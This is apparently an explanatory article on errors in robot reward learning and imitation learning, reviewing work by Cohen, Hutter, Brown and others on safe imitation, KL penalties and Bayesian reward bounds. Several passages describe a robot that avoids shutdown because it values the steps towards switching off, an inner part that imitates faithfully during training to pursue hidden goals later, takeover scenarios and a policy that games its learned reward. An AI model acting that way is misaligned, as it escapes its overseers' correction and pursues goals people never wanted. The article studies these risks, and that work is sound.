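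The confusion can arise from ordinary reward learning. Suppose people comparing two clips count what they expect to happen next, as in Marklund and Van Roy's earlier model, but the robot assumes they count only the rewards within each clip. If the clips are single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, then even with unlimited data the robot learns V plus a constant, so κ is 1. With longer clips it learns a mixture of r and V. These results concern choices between clips, but demonstrations can lead to a similar error, such as mistaking someone who wants coffee for someone who likes pressing the left-hand button.

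The proof about small values of κ covers only the three-state environment, and Marklund and colleagues expect few real learned rewards to be an exact mixture of this kind. The harm also varies. A robot stuck at a coffee machine does nothing irreversible, and someone will soon notice the missing coffee, whereas a dangerous shortcut may go unnoticed until the robot soaks a laptop. The error is more serious if it makes the robot hard to stop. If the person wants the robot to switch itself off, but the robot has learned to value the steps towards switching off, it gets more reward by staying on and repeating them.

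### Is it safer to copy people?

A robot that only copies people doesn't infer a goal, so it can't infer the wrong one, and it doesn't search for shortcuts that nobody has taken. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that this makes advanced imitators unlikely to cause human extinction. No human has gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. A system that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and training pushes imitators towards good imitation.

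They also answer six arguments that it could happen anyway. Three of these suppose that some part of the imitator has goals of its own:

- To predict people well, the imitator may need a part that decides what to pay attention to, and that part might seize resources to improve its predictions. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part's choices have only ever affected the calculation it belongs to. The simplest conclusion for it to draw is that they affect nothing else.
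- To predict someone who makes plans, the imitator must itself be able to plan. They reply that working out a plan is not the same as carrying it out.
- A part with its own goals might imitate people faithfully during training in order to pursue those goals later. They reply that some other part must be doing the imitating, so the scheming part adds nothing to accuracy and training should wear it away. They admit that this isn't a knockdown argument, because it depends on how the network is built.

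The other three concern what the imitator might learn from its data. David Krueger suggested that "do the job in the best possible way" is often a simpler rule than "do the job as a person would", so an imitator might learn it by accident. If every demonstrator took the shortest route to the desk, both rules would fit, just as "get the coin" and "go to the end" both fitted the CoinRun levels. Cohen and Hutter reply that the imitator has to fit all of its data, and that most of it clearly shows people planning imperfectly.

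Another suggestion is that the imitator might treat its output as a story about an AI that conquers the world, and continue the story. But a human author couldn't write a plan that would work, so a good imitation wouldn't contain one either. The strangest suggestion is that the imitator might treat it as possible that intelligent beings supply its data and plan to slip in harmful "mistakes" later. Cohen and Hutter think that a simpler hypothesis explains the same data without the beings.

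Their replies are mostly convincing where the imitator meets situations like those in its data. But nobody has had the chance to take over the world, so the data can't show how people would behave if they did. An imitator might also have abilities that no person has. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks (2025)* points out that these systems learn from almost everything people have written, not from one person, and could add software tools, very fast search and copies of themselves.

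For a household robot, the more immediate problem is bad imitation. Cohen and Hutter assume an imitator that is good at predicting what a person would do in its current situation. The robots in the LIBERO-PRO tests were bad at this, and closed their grippers where an object used to be. If a cat were asleep there, the movement would still be very close to the demonstrated one, but no person would make it with the cat there.

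*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) addresses the problem that one mistake can lead to completely different events. Its imitator deliberately underestimates the probability of each action, and the remaining probability is the chance that it asks the person. Suppose two models of the person are still plausible. One gives a 90% chance of going round the laptop and a 10% chance of going over it, and the other gives 60% and 40%. The robot takes the lower figure for each action, so it goes round 60% of the time, goes over 10% of the time and asks the other 30% of the time.

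"Fully General Online Imitation Learning" studies an imitator that can ask the person it is copying what to do. It proves that if an event would have been unlikely with the person acting the whole time, its probability stays below a certain limit when the imitator acts instead. The imitator's questions also quickly become less frequent. The result covers minor events, such as a dropped cup, as well as extinction, but it concerns an idealised learner and requires a person who is available to answer.

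### Why a stronger planner needs a more exact goal

The same slightly wrong goal can be harmless in one robot and dangerous in another. In alignment research, *narrow value learning* means methods that aim to produce the right behaviour in a limited setting, without expecting it to carry over to very different ones. Behavioural cloning is narrow in this sense, and so is most IRL, which tries to match the demonstrator. *Ambitious value learning* aims to capture what people care about in an explicit utility function, a score that can depend on everything that has happened. *What is ambitious value learning?* explains that a more capable system could then maximise that function and do better for people than they could do for themselves.

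A robot that only has to match people can tolerate some errors in its goal because it stays near behaviour that people have already tried, but one that searches for something better is more likely to find plans that its goal scores wrongly. Suppose that one plan in a hundred gets an excellent score from the learned reward but is terrible for the person. A robot that compares ten plans has about a 10% chance of finding such a plan, and one that compares a thousand is almost certain to. It will then carry out the terrible plan because it picks the highest score. In the coffee example, a weak planner might consider only small changes to the demonstrated route. A stronger one would find the way over the laptop, and a still stronger one might save more time by shoving the cup across the keyboard.

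To do better than people, the robot also has to know which parts of their behaviour are mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that it can't learn this from behaviour alone. *What is ambitious value learning?* sets aside several other problems by assuming unlimited data and computing power. In practice, a robot might act before it has finished learning the utility function, or meet situations where the function is no longer valid.

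One common compromise lets a system pursue a learned reward but penalises it for straying from a policy trained by imitation. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, examine whether this works. For each action, the penalty is

log( π(a | s) / π_base(a | s) )

where π_base is the imitating policy. In an unfamiliar room, a careful imitator can't rule out that a person would shove the cup across the keyboard, so it might give that action a probability of one in a thousand. A robot that is certain to take the action then has a penalty of log 1,000, or about 6.9. If the penalty has a weight of 1 and the shove earns more than 6.9 in extra reward, the robot will do it.

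Cohen and colleagues show that the penalty is unreliable when the imitating policy is a Bayesian prediction of what a trusted person would do. Their result concerns an idealised predictor, so it is a reason for caution about careful imitators in general rather than a measurement of any real one. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* also proposes using an imitator that asks when it is unsure, like the one from 2021. In theory this could prevent any action the demonstrators never attempt, but how to build a practical version is an open question. Christiano's approval-seeking agents are another attempt to rely less on an inferred goal.

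### Putting a limit on the risk

A robot that keeps many possible rewards, instead of settling on one, can check how badly a plan would turn out under the less favourable ones. Suppose it is back in the room where the only way round the laptop takes 30 steps, and it thinks there is a 90% chance that the laptop penalty is 5 and a 10% chance that it is 50. The direct route has an average return of −13.5, which is much better than −30 for the long way round. But there is a 10% chance that the direct route's return is −54, so a cautious robot would go round or ask.

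*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) made this kind of check practical for tasks with camera-like images. Ordinary Bayesian IRL must compute the best behaviour for every reward it evaluates, which would have taken over ten hours per reward in the video games tested. The paper's method, Bayesian REX, starts from a set of demonstrations and judgements about which are better. It trains a neural network to summarise each image as 64 features, then uses the Boltzmann formula to score possible sets of weights θ by how well they predict the judgements. The program calculates each demonstration's feature totals only once, so an ordinary laptop could produce 100,000 plausible sets of weights in about five minutes.

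To evaluate a policy π, the program estimates its expected feature totals μ(π) and computes the return θ·μ(π) for every set of weights θ. The average of these returns is the policy's predicted performance. The 5th percentile is a cautious estimate, because the policy does at least that well under 95% of the plausible rewards.

Checking the 5th percentile of predicted reward as well as the average exposed a bad policy in the game Beam Rider. Across four policies of increasing skill, the predicted average rose from 17 to 58 and the 5th percentile from 8 to 32. A policy that did nothing had a higher predicted average than any of them, 103, apparently because the learned rewards gave it a little for every moment the game continued. But its 5th percentile was −1,557, and its true score was zero.

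In Breakout, however, the cautious estimate was misleading. A policy that scored 401 in the real game had a 5th percentile of −370, while one that never released the ball had a 5th percentile of 1. The best demonstration scored only 32, so the good policy was hitting bricks that no demonstration had reached, and the demonstrations didn't show whether hitting them was desirable. When Brown and colleagues added one game by each policy to the ranked demonstrations, the 5th percentiles changed to 289 and −13.5. A low estimate can therefore mean that a policy is unfamiliar rather than bad, in which case the robot should ask about it.

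If none of the possible rewards includes the laptop, the 5th percentile will be just as wrong as the average. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism (2020)* studies a more generally cautious agent, which plans for bad cases and has a human mentor. But the paper acknowledges that a plain imitator should also mostly act as the mentor would, and its arguments that the pessimistic agent would do better are largely informal.

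*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) still treats this problem as unsolved. It retells the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and suggests that the genie should have checked whether he meant food too. The paper calls for methods that can handle complex environments and that keep learning about the reward as they act, especially when uncertainty about it creates a large risk.

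### The errors compared

| Error | Typical harm | What limits it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning only the outcome | Damage or broken rules on the way to the goal, often irreversible | Evidence from the undamaged room; rewards for keeping future tasks possible | Objects that people never came near; features the designer left out |
| Treating a means as an end | The robot repeats a useful step and never finishes | Separating rewards from expectations about what follows; payments that the robot loses when it moves on | Even slight confusion can be enough when the real reward is rare |
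| Copying an action whose effects have changed | A familiar movement that now drops, spills or hits something | Asking the person when plausible models of them disagree | No practical version of the imitator with proven limits; someone must be there to answer |
| Giving a strong planner a slightly wrong goal | Extreme plans that score well and that nobody would want | Staying close to demonstrated behaviour; checking plans against many possible rewards | Imitators that can't rule out strange actions; a true reward that isn't among the possibilities |
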